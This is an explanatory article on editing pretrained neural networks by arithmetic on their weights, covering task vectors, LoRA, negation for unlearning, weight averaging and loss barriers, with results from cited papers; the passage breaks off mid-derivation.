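# Editing pretrained models with task vectors and weight averaging, and how far this can follow change over time

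## What does it mean to edit a model by arithmetic on its weights?

Task arithmetic changes a trained neural network's behaviour by doing arithmetic on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. It represents the effect of a round of training as the difference between the weights before and after. Researchers can add this difference to a model, subtract it, scale it down or combine it with others, without further training. Closely related methods average the weights of several models. Researchers use these edits to give one model the skills of several, or to suppress unwanted behaviour.

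A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", a good one gives "blue" a much higher probability than "refrigerator". In a neural language model, numbers called weights, or parameters, determine these probabilities. The program turns the text into numbers, combines them with large tables of weights in one layer after another, and converts the result into a probability for each possible next word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Judging by the list in Song and Zheng's (2026) survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the downloadable models that people most often edit by arithmetic on their weights have between half a billion and 405 billion.

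Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they start from random values and repeatedly adjust the weights to make the words in a huge collection of text more probable. The result is the base model. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights further on a much smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as news articles paired with their summaries. Between these stages, some developers continue pretraining on unlabelled text close to the intended use. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) describe this pipeline in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*.

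A model with d weights is a point in a d-dimensional space, just as a model with two weights would be a point on a sheet of paper. The ordinary operations still work when d is 175 billion. Two points have a difference, the difference has a length and a direction, and two differences have an angle between them. Fine-tuning moves the model from one point to another, usually a short distance away.

### The task vector

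Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference between those two points its name. Write θ_pre for the weights of the base model and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning on some task. The task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

with the subtraction done weight by weight. The edit is

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ,

where λ, the coefficient, is a single number that sets how far to move and in which direction.

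If a model has three weights, θ_pre = (0.50, −1.20, 2.00), and fine-tuning on film reviews changes them to θ_ft = (0.70, −1.30, 2.00), the task vector is the difference, θ_ft − θ_pre = (0.20, −0.10, 0.00). Fine-tuning did not change the third weight, so adding any multiple of this vector to the model will not change it either.

| Coefficient λ | Resulting weights | What the edit does |
|---|---|---|
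| 0 | (0.50, −1.20, 2.00) | leaves the base model as it was |
| 0.5 | (0.60, −1.25, 2.00) | stops halfway to the fine-tuned model |
| 1 | (0.70, −1.30, 2.00) | gives back the fine-tuned model exactly |
| 2 | (0.90, −1.40, 2.00) | goes as far again in the same direction |
| −1 | (0.30, −1.10, 2.00) | moves away from the fine-tuned model |

For λ between 0 and 1, the edited weights are a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, because θ_pre + λτ equals (1 − λ)θ_pre + λθ_ft. This is called weight interpolation. Values of λ above 1 or below 0 give weights outside the segment between the two models, which is called extrapolation.

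Suppose a second fine-tuning run, on legal contracts, starts from the same base and produces the vector (−0.10, 0.30, 0.40). Adding both vectors to the base gives a new model, (0.60, −1.00, 2.40). Averaging the two fine-tuned models gives (0.55, −1.10, 2.20), which is the base plus half of each vector. Adding task vectors and averaging models are therefore much the same operation with different coefficients, and people call both merging.

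Scaling a task vector scales the change in the weights exactly, but not the change in the model's output, because a network multiplies the effects of its weights together as a signal passes through the layers. If the toy model's output were its first weight times its second, the output would be −0.60 for the base and −0.91 after fine-tuning. Adding half the vector would give −0.75, almost exactly halfway. Adding ten times the vector would give −5.50, whereas a straight line through the first two values would give −3.70. Researchers have to measure whether a real model still works after an edit.

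Ilharco and colleagues choose the coefficient λ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data, meaning examples of the task set aside from training. So the edit needs no further training, but in their experiments it does need some data to tune λ.

The vector and the model that receives it must share an architecture, the same arrangement of layers and tables, or there is nothing to add weight by weight. Ilharco and colleagues also restricted themselves to models that can take on a new task without gaining any new weights. The edited model is the same size as the base and costs the same to run. (They use "editing" for any change made after pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning included. The narrower sense, arithmetic on weights that already exist, is the one that matters here.)

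### Low-rank updates

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and leaves behind a second model as big as the first. Many researchers therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, built as the product of two thin matrices:

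W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses a small value for r, the rank. With r = 1, every row of BA is a multiple of the same row, so the update has very little freedom. A larger r gives it more. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model.

Some of GPT-3's matrices are 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers each, while a rank-4 update to one of them takes only 98,304. By adapting only two kinds of matrix at that rank, Hu and colleagues cut the file they had to store for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They expected this to work because they hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is itself close to low-rank. The test scores were consistent with this. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, the base-size RoBERTa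 model averaged 87.2 with LoRA, training 0.3 million numbers, compared with a previously published 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million.

After training, one can add BA to W₀ once and store the sum, so the model has its original shape and runs at its original speed. Hu and colleagues switch tasks by subtracting BA and adding another product, B′A′. This is arithmetic on weights, because the update added to W₀, which is BA multiplied by LoRA's fixed scaling constant, is that matrix's part of the task vector.

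In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) made time vectors, which are task vectors from fine-tuning on the text of a single year or month. They trained their two larger models with LoRA at rank 8, merged the LoRA update into the weights, and then subtracted the base model's weights. The time vectors for these two models are therefore zero in every matrix that LoRA did not adapt, and have rank at most 8 in the rest.

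### How researchers score an edited model

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when one answer is much more common than the others, and the balance of answers can shift over the years. Luu and colleagues collected tweets by American politicians for the task of naming the author's party. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. If the ratios were exactly two to one, a classifier that always outputs "Republican" would score 67% in 2015 and 33% in 2020.

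Macro F1 partly corrects for this. For each label, precision is the share of items given that label that actually have it, and recall is the share of items with that label that the model labels correctly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1. The always-Republican classifier gets an F1 of 0.80 for Republicans and 0 for Democrats in the first year, so its macro F1 is 0.40. When the ratio reverses, its macro F1 still drops to 0.25. Part of a fall in macro F1 over time can therefore come from a change in the mix of answers rather than a change in the language.

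Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the inverse of the probability that the model assigns to the text, scaled for length by taking the Nth root, where N is the number of words or word-pieces:

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N).

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate perplexity with a language of three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text in that language, because it is choosing among three equally likely words at every step. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on a text of four reds followed by a blue. They caution that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better results on a practical task. They also warn that perplexity will be artificially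 low if the test text was in the training data. This is a problem for any study of change over time, since a base model's pretraining text may already include the period under test.

The usual measure for summaries is ROUGE-L, one of a family that Lin (2004) introduced in *ROUGE* to score a machine's summary by its overlap with summaries that people wrote. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the human summary is "the council approved the new budget" and the machine's is "the council passed the budget", the shared sequence is "the council the budget". That is four of the machine's five words and four of the human's six, which combine into a score of about 0.73, or 73 on the hundred-point scale that many papers use. The measure is crude, since the machine's summary would have scored the same with "rejected" in place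 of "passed".

### Two things with similar names

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presents ROME, a method that changes a model's weights to alter a single fact. In the standard example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME picks one matrix in a middle layer and finds the vector it receives when the model processes "Space Needle". It then computes the output that would lead the model to say "Paris", and adds a rank-one update that makes the matrix produce this output while disturbing its other contents as little as possible. In tests on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the new (false) statement became more probable than the true one in all cases, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was paraphrased.

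A ROME edit resembles a tiny LoRA update and is also added to the weights. The user of ROME chooses a fact in advance and computes a change for it, whereas a task vector contains whatever changes fine-tuning on a dataset produced, spread over many matrices, without anyone specifying them. ROME edits one fact at a time, so it would be a slow way to keep a model up to date with a year of news, and Meng and colleagues did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale updating.

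The term "task vector" can also cause confusion because it has a second meaning. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses it for something found in a model's activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while processing a particular input. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will output "Yellow", having picked up the rule from two examples. Hendel and colleagues copied the activations at the final arrow, partway through the layers, and inserted them into a run of the same model that had seen no examples. The model then applied the rule with 80 to 90% of its usual accuracy, against 10 to 20% without the insertion. They credit Ilharco and colleagues with the term and say that they "overload" it. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related kind of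 vector.

Recent papers such as *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) still use "task vector" in the activation sense, so a title alone often doesn't show which kind a paper is about. Inserting activations doesn't change any weights, and its effect ends when the insertion stops. From here on, "task vector" means a difference between weights.

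### Following a changing world

Temporal misalignment is a gap in time between a model's training data and the data people use it on. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text entered its training data, though *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives reasons not to rely on the dates developers publish. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), models rarely get major updates after their cutoffs because further training of a large model is often impractical and can damage its existing abilities.

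Weight arithmetic takes little compute by comparison, which raises the question of whether it can keep a model up to date as the world changes. If fine-tuning on text from 2016 moves a model's weights in one direction and fine-tuning on text from 2020 moves them in another, a point between the two might suit 2018, and a point further along might suit a future year. Nylund and colleagues report encouraging results for the years in between. Extrapolating to a future year is harder even to set up, because researchers usually choose a coefficient by trying several on held-out data, which doesn't yet exist for that year.

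## What do adding, subtracting and combining task vectors do?

Ilharco and colleagues tested three operations. Negation subtracts a task vector from the base model to weaken a behaviour. Addition puts several task vectors into one model to combine their skills. Analogy uses the vectors of three related tasks, A, B and C, to build one for a fourth task with little or no data. In each case, they multiply a vector by λ and add it to the base model. That vector is −τ for negation, τ₁ + τ₂ + … for addition, and τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) for analogy. The multiplier λ is positive in all three cases because the vector for negation already includes the minus sign.

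Their image experiments use CLIP, an OpenAI model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written labels. They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP, the largest being ViT-L/14, on eight separate tasks: recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, scenes, satellite images (two datasets), handwritten digits (MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN).

### Subtracting a vector

An edit that makes a model forget traffic signs should leave the rest of its abilities alone. To check this, Ilharco and colleagues also measured accuracy on a control task, the general image collection ImageNet. They tried values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. These are the results for ViT-L/14, averaged over the eight target tasks:

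| Model | Target accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Random vector added | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |

The random vector had little effect on target-task accuracy, even though it had the same length as the task vector in every layer, so the direction of the edit matters and not just its size. Gradient ascent reverses fine-tuning, making the right answer less probable at each step. It wiped out the model's accuracy on the target tasks and most of its accuracy on ImageNet.

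That last comparison makes negation look better than it is, because it scales the negated task vector by a carefully chosen λ but applies the gradient-ascent edit in full. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues moved the base model only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model and got better trade-offs than with negation. Much of negation's advantage in the table therefore comes from controlling the size of the edit.

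Results also varied a lot from task to task. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but on scenes only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Overlap between scenes and ImageNet seems to explain little of this difference, since taking buildings and landscapes out of the control set only lowered the 50.8% to 48.1%. The gain from fine-tuning was a better predictor. Of the eight tasks, scenes had both the smallest gain from fine-tuning and the smallest drop from negation. If the base model is already good at a task, fine-tuning can improve it only a little, and the resulting vector gives only a vague direction to move away from. Negation is therefore least reliable for behaviours that a model already shows strongly, which are often the ones people most want to remove.

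For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, on highly toxic reader comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the base model. They had each model write 1,000 texts starting with the words "I don't care if this is controversial" and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. The base model produced 4.8% toxic texts, the fine-tuned model 57% and the model with the vector subtracted 0.8%. Fine-tuning on harmless comments, the more obvious remedy, lowered the rate to 1.8%. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which rose from 16.4 to 16.9 after the subtraction. They had chosen the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's, so the rise was limited in advance.

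The effect was weaker in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell from 3.7% to 2.5% (from 37 texts to 25), which could be due to chance.

Negation also has less effect on a language model's ability to answer questions correctly. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, reran the experiment with the same 95% rule on CLIP and on T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. Average target accuracy fell by 24 to 45 points in the three CLIP models but only by 10 to 13 points in three sizes of T5. They conclude that language tasks are inherently harder to negate without harming the control task. The tests could also explain part of the gap, since guessing scores 50% on any question with two possible answers.

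### Adding vectors

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Ilharco and colleagues divide a merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on that task alone. A score of 100% means the two models are equally accurate. Adding two of the image vectors gave an average of 98.9% across all pairs. Adding all eight gave 91.2% in the best model, compared with 99.4% for a single model trained on the eight tasks together.

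The 91.2% depends on using a large model. When Iurada and colleagues repeated the addition, ViT-L/14 reached 90.1% and the two smaller versions of CLIP only about 77%. Even so, the edit made the smaller models much better at the tasks. For instance, it raised ViT-B/32's average accuracy from 47.7% to 71.3%. The missing accuracy results from interference between the vectors, which methods such as TIES and DARE try to reduce.

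Adding task vectors can work even when the models were not fine-tuned with this in mind. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six T5 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, that other people had fine-tuned for varied tasks, such as judging film reviews and summarising news. Adding pairs of these models' task vectors produced models that kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance. The researchers also tried to improve models that were already fine-tuned by searching 427 downloadable checkpoints for the one whose vector helped most. Despite this wide search, the average score over four language-understanding tasks rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

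Why do the vectors not simply ruin one another? Ilharco and colleagues looked at the angles between them, using cosine similarity:

cos(τ₁, τ₂) = (τ₁ · τ₂) / (‖τ₁‖ ‖τ₂‖).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors weight by weight and sums the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The value is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The toy vectors are (0.20, −0.10, 0.00) from film reviews and (−0.10, 0.30, 0.40) from legal contracts. Their cosine similarity is about −0.44, an angle of 116 degrees, so each partly undoes the other when they are added.

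The real task vectors were mostly close to orthogonal, and Ilharco and colleagues speculate that this is why they can be added with little interference. But two random directions in a space of many millions of dimensions are also nearly always close to orthogonal, so the result is not very surprising. The exceptions are more informative, because fine-tuning on similar tasks evidently moves the weights in partly the same direction. Similarity was highest between the two satellite collections and among handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, all of which involve reading digits.

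Fine-tuning settings also matter. Higher learning rates, which mean larger weight updates at each step, hurt merged models more than they hurt the individual ones. Training length mattered less, since vectors taken after a few hundred steps worked almost as well as the final ones.

### Analogies

The third operation borrows its form from word puzzles: A is to B as C is to D. If the step from A to B resembles the step from C to D, then

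τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A).

Ilharco and colleagues applied this to product and business reviews. Suppose that someone wants a model to tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp but has labels only for reviews on Amazon. Unlabelled text is available from both sites. They fine-tuned T5 on the labelled Amazon reviews to get a sentiment vector, and on plain text from each site to get two language-modelling vectors. The estimate for Yelp sentiment is the Amazon sentiment vector plus the difference between the two language-modelling vectors, Yelp minus Amazon. In that difference, whatever the two sites have in common should cancel, leaving what is particular to Yelp. They ran the experiment in both directions (figures are accuracy in %):

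| Target and model | Trained on the other site's labels | Analogy | Trained on the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, T5-small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, T5-base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp, T5-large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon, T5-small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon, T5-base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon, T5-large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

In all six rows, the model built by analogy scores between 0.1 and 1.9 points higher than the model trained on the other site's labels. It closes between a fifth and four fifths of the gap to a model trained on the target site's labels. That gap is small, since a model trained on one site's reviews already does well on the other's.

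This experiment used eleven values for each of two coefficients, one for the sentiment vector and one for both language-modelling vectors. Picking the best of the 121 resulting models requires labelled reviews. If those reviews come from the target site, the method still needs some target labels, although a validation set can be much smaller than a training set.

A second experiment combined photographs and sketches. To recognise sketches of lions, for example, it would start with the vector for sketches of dogs, add the vector for photographs of lions and subtract the vector for photographs of dogs. (The actual experiment split 125 classes into two groups.) Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average over the unedited CLIP models, about as much as from collecting and labelling a hundred examples of the target group. The gain was about 6 points when sketches were the target, but only half a point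 when photographs were. Because the comparison is with unedited models, it doesn't show how much of the gain would have come from the vector for other sketches alone.

The most striking analogy result comes from a small test with fifty pictures each of kings, queens, men and women. Adding the queen vector to the difference between the man and woman vectors raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on kings from 0 to 100% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by one point. However, the starting accuracy was zero by design. CLIP can already recognize kings, so the researchers named the new category "something" to simulate an unfamiliar concept. The model then chose between "something" and the thousand ImageNet classes. "Queen" was not an option, so a model that answered "something" to any portrait would have scored just as well. The sentiment experiment has a stronger baseline and is better evidence that analogies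 work.

### Choosing how far to move

An edit's effect on the target usually grows as λ increases from 0. In the negation experiments, target accuracy at first fell faster than ImageNet accuracy, which is why some values of λ are useful. With a random vector, the two accuracies fell together.

When Ilharco and colleagues added several task vectors, values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best. Geometry may partly explain this. If eight vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, their sum is √8, or about 2.8, times as long as each. A λ of 0.35 shrinks the sum to the length of a single task vector, but it moves the model only about a third of the way along each task's vector.

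No formula gives the best coefficient in advance. In *Investigating Task Arithmetic for Zero-Shot Information Retrieval*, Braga, Kasela and colleagues (2025) tried ten values from 0.1 to 1 when adding a biomedical or scientific vector to search models. They scored the models by NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank nearer the top of the first ten results. On validation queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, T5-base scored 0.712 at a coefficient of 0.1, peaked at 0.722 at 0.7 and fell to 0.640 at 1. On the same queries, RoBERTa-base did best at 0.3 and T5-Large at 0.9.

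So λ has to be set by measurement, and the data needed depend on the operation. For negation, Ilharco and colleagues needed only control data to set λ, because their rule was to make it as large as performance on the control task allowed. They needed target data only to measure how much the model had forgotten. For addition and analogy, the goal is high performance on the target task, and control data cannot show which λ achieves that. Choosing λ therefore takes labeled examples of the target task, or at least of a similar one. Braga and colleagues tuned the coefficient on two collections and then used it on two others, about COVID-19 and scientific citations. All five of their models improved on both, though some of the gains were tiny.

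### Search and reasoning

Merging has become mainstream in language-model development, according to Song and Zheng, and plain task arithmetic is still used alongside more elaborate methods. Task arithmetic is well suited to search because good training data for search exist mainly for general web queries in English, while people have already published models fine-tuned for many specialist fields and languages. Braga and colleagues took models trained on MS-MARCO, a standard set of web queries, and added the task vector of a published model for the new field or language. A keyword search found a hundred candidate documents for each query, and the merged model helped rank them.

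They had no data to tune the coefficient for languages, so they left it at 1. NDCG@10 rose from 0.234 to 0.278 for French, from 0.379 to 0.405 for Spanish and from 0.513 to 0.537 for German. They describe this as injecting knowledge of a language into the search model, but some of the improvement must have another source. Adding an English vector to the same model, which had already learned to search in English, raised its score on English queries from 0.398 to 0.435, a bigger relative gain than for Spanish or German.

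In biomedical and scientific search, however, most of the merged models did worse with a coefficient of 1 than the search models they started from. T5-base's score on SciFact fell from 0.726 to 0.686, but rose to 0.748 when Braga and colleagues tuned the coefficient to 0.7. For Llama-2-7B, the largest model they tried, even a tuned coefficient barely changed the score on the COVID-19 collection (0.810 before, 0.812 after) and slightly lowered it on SciFact.

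Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, transferred reasoning ability using the difference term of an analogy. They took two published versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that had been trained on the same school mathematics problems, one by imitating worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's should cancel what both learned about mathematics and leave what reinforcement learning contributed. They added this difference to Qwen's ordinary instruction-following model.

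Adding the vector raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score from 45.1% to 47.7% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 54.9% to 57.1% on a programming test. Zbeeb and colleagues highlight a higher GSM8K score of 50.0%, but they got it by also telling the edited model to "think step by step". They did not give the unedited model that instruction, so only the first 2.6 points of the gain are clearly due to the vector. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score from 50.0% to 48.1%, and a coefficient of 0.5 gave 47.2%. These are single runs, and the unedited model scores 45.1% in one table and 45.7% in another, so differences of a point or less mean little. Subtracting the vector cut the score to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector holds reasoning ability, but ruling out general damage would require testing a random vector of the same length.

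### Does negation remove knowledge or hide it?

Negation now gets most attention as a method of unlearning, which means making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain private, copyrighted or dangerous data, without retraining it. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes the basic method for unlearning private information in speech models, which is to fine-tune the base model on the private data alone and subtract the resulting vector from the model in use. Whoever runs the model can adjust λ afterwards to balance forgetting against general ability.

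Other work changes how the vector is made. *NegMerge* (2024) computes several vectors for the same data and subtracts only the entries whose signs agree, which changes just 5 to 10% of the weights. *Unmerge* (2026) estimates which part of the existing model's task vector comes from the data the model should forget, so it doesn't need a separate fine-tuning run.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that negation does less damage than gradient ascent in a single round of unlearning, but that the damage builds up over repeated requests. *CATA* (2026) examines the opposite failure, in which knowledge that a model had apparently forgotten comes back after later requests.

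That the knowledge can come back suggests that negation never removed it. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) separate methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to keep it out of the output. They place negation in the first group, but report evidence that knowledge is even easier to recover after negation than after gradient ascent. They tentatively suggest that this is because λ has to stay small to protect the model's other abilities, which limits how much the model can forget. Rules like the 95% threshold on ImageNet impose this limit. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) had already found that fine-tuning and negating was not enough to remove all harmful knowledge. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six methods,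 including negation, and found much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge still in the models.

The original image experiments contain a hint of the same thing. MNIST has ten digits in roughly equal numbers, so a model that could no longer tell them apart would be right about 10% of the time. After negation, ViT-L/14 was right 2.7% of the time, which is so far below chance that its answers must still depend on which digit is in the picture.

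Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A chatbot that no longer produces toxic text may be good enough even if it is still able to, but as Ren and colleagues point out, a legal duty to delete someone's data may require actually removing it from the model.

It is difficult to test whether information has been removed from a model. A common method is to train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to detect the information in the model's internal activations. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that probes recovered a forgotten image class with 70 to 83% accuracy from models whose own outputs were almost never right about it, though those models had been unlearned by methods other than task-vector negation. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that a probe also does fairly well on a model that never saw the class, because features learned from other images carry over. A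 high probe score therefore shows little unless it is compared with the score of a model retrained without the data.

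## When can the weights of several models be averaged?

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks usually produces a useless one. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues showed this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) with pairs of image classifiers that started from the same random weights. The two networks in each pair were trained on the same pictures, but in a different order and with different random alterations. Both learned the task, but on the straight line between their weights, the error rose to the level of random guessing. The only exception was a small network for recognizing handwritten digits.

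Models fine-tuned from the same base usually still work when their weights are combined. For example, adding eight task vectors to CLIP kept about 91% of the separate models' accuracy.

### Why independently trained networks do not mix

A layer of a network consists of hidden units. Each unit computes a number from the outputs of the layer before it and passes the result on. The order of the units is arbitrary. If someone swaps two of them and moves their incoming and outgoing weights along with them, the network's output stays the same for every input. Researchers call this permutation symmetry. In the notation that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa use in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), reordering layer ℓ gives

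W′_ℓ = P W_ℓ,  b′_ℓ = P b_ℓ,  W′_(ℓ+1) = W_(ℓ+1) Pᵀ,

where P is a matrix that shuffles the units, b_ℓ holds the constants that the units add to their inputs, and Pᵀ undoes the shuffle in the next layer.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both compute the same function. For example, suppose a network with two hidden units outputs v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x) for an input x. Model A has w = (2, −2) and v = (1, 3). Model B is the same network with its units swapped, so w = (−2, 2) and v = (3, 1). Both models output 2 when x is 1 and 6 when x is −1. Their average has w = (0, 0) and v = (2, 2), so it outputs 0 for every input.

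Real networks have far more possible orders. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^3498 equivalent versions of a small network with three layers of 512 units, and about 10^55109 of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Two separate training runs therefore have practically no chance of ending with their units in matching order.

Ainsworth and colleagues therefore reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. Their fastest method needs no data. It goes through the layers one at a time, picks the order that brings the two networks' weights closest together, and repeats until nothing changes, which takes from a few seconds to a few minutes. After reordering, they could average two independently trained ResNets for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with no rise in loss. (Loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when a model gives the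 right answers a low probability.)

Reordering doesn't always work. Some loss remained on ImageNet, and Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can reconcile, although ordinary training would be unlikely to find them. To merge more than two networks, the original method aligns each one with the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the mean of unaligned networks may be a bad network. It merges them in pairs instead, then merges the results in pairs, and so on.

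### Loss barriers and the shared base

To measure whether two networks can be averaged, Frankle and colleagues test 30 evenly spaced points on the line between them. If E(W) is the error of a network with weights W, the barrier between W₁ and W₂ is

max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)],

where the maximum is over all α from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero (they allow up to two percentage points), the networks have linear mode connectivity, a term that *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits to them. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of low error between independently trained networks. These are no help for averaging, because an average of two networks always lies on the straight line.

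Frankle and colleagues then trained one network for a while, copied it and trained the two copies separately. Copying after 3% of training was enough to remove the barrier for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, but ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 20%. Copies made later also had less training left in which to drift apart, but in the smaller networks the result was the same when every copy got a full-length training run.

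Fine-tuned models share even more of their training, since each starts as a copy of the fully pretrained network. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it twice on the same new task, using photographs, quick drawings or chest X-rays. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned networks. Pairs trained on the same data from random weights had clear barriers, even when both networks started from identical weights.

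Fine-tuned pairs also end up closer together. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks were 178 units apart in weight space and two trained from random weights 822. Song and Zheng give a standard bound that shows why this helps:

L(½θ₁ + ½θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L is the loss and K limits how sharply it can curve. With the same K, the bound for the clip-art pair that began from the pretrained network is about 21 times tighter. But distance cannot be the whole explanation. On the X-rays the two distances were 200 and 255, which is not a large difference, and only the second pair had a barrier. Song and Zheng offer another reason, which is that fine-tuning leaves each hidden unit in roughly the role it had in the base model. The units of the two models therefore still match, and nobody has to reorder them.

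Models fine-tuned from the same base can't always be averaged. *Model soups* (2022) by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues reports a barrier between two fine-tuned CLIP models when one was trained with ten times the learning rate of the other. Large steps can move a model out of the region where it started.

### Averaging the checkpoints of one run

The safest models to average are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during a single training run. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) call this stochastic weight averaging. They train a network almost to the end in the usual way, then continue with a learning rate that stays fairly high or repeatedly rises and falls. At regular intervals they add the current weights w to a running average of the n checkpoints so far:

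w_avg ← (n · w_avg + w) / (n + 1).

Because the steps are large, the run keeps moving around a region of good weights without settling in the middle, and the average of its checkpoints lies nearer the middle. The largest improvement came from a network trained from scratch at a constant learning rate on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Individual checkpoints were right about 65% of the time, but the average of all checkpoints from epoch 140 to epoch 300 was right 81.7% of the time (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The gain over good conventional training is much smaller. With equally long runs, the same kind of network scored 80.8% conventionally and 81.5% with averaging.

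The averaged network behaves much like an ensemble, a group of models that answer together by averaging their outputs. To see why, write each checkpoint as wᵢ = w_avg + Δᵢ. For small Δᵢ, its output is approximately

f(wᵢ) ≈ f(w_avg) + ∇f(w_avg) · Δᵢ,

with an error of order Δ². The Δᵢ add up to zero, so the middle terms cancel when one averages over the checkpoints. The average of the outputs is then almost the output of the average. In a test on CIFAR-100, the averaged network and the ensemble gave the same label to 95% of pictures, while successive checkpoints agreed on at most 87%. An ensemble of ten models costs ten times as much to run as one model, whereas the averaged network costs no more than a single checkpoint.

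Language-model developers have begun to average checkpoints instead of using learning-rate decay, the gradual reduction of the learning rate near the end of pretraining. Decay improves the final model, but developers have to decide in advance when to start. If they later want to train for longer, they must go back to a checkpoint from before the decay. With a constant learning rate, they can average recent checkpoints whenever they need a finished model, then continue training from the latest checkpoint.

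Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *WSM* why the two methods are related. Suppose training makes three updates g₁, g₂ and g₃ after checkpoint θ₀, so that θ₁ = θ₀ − g₁, θ₂ = θ₀ − g₁ − g₂, and so on. The plain average of the four checkpoints is

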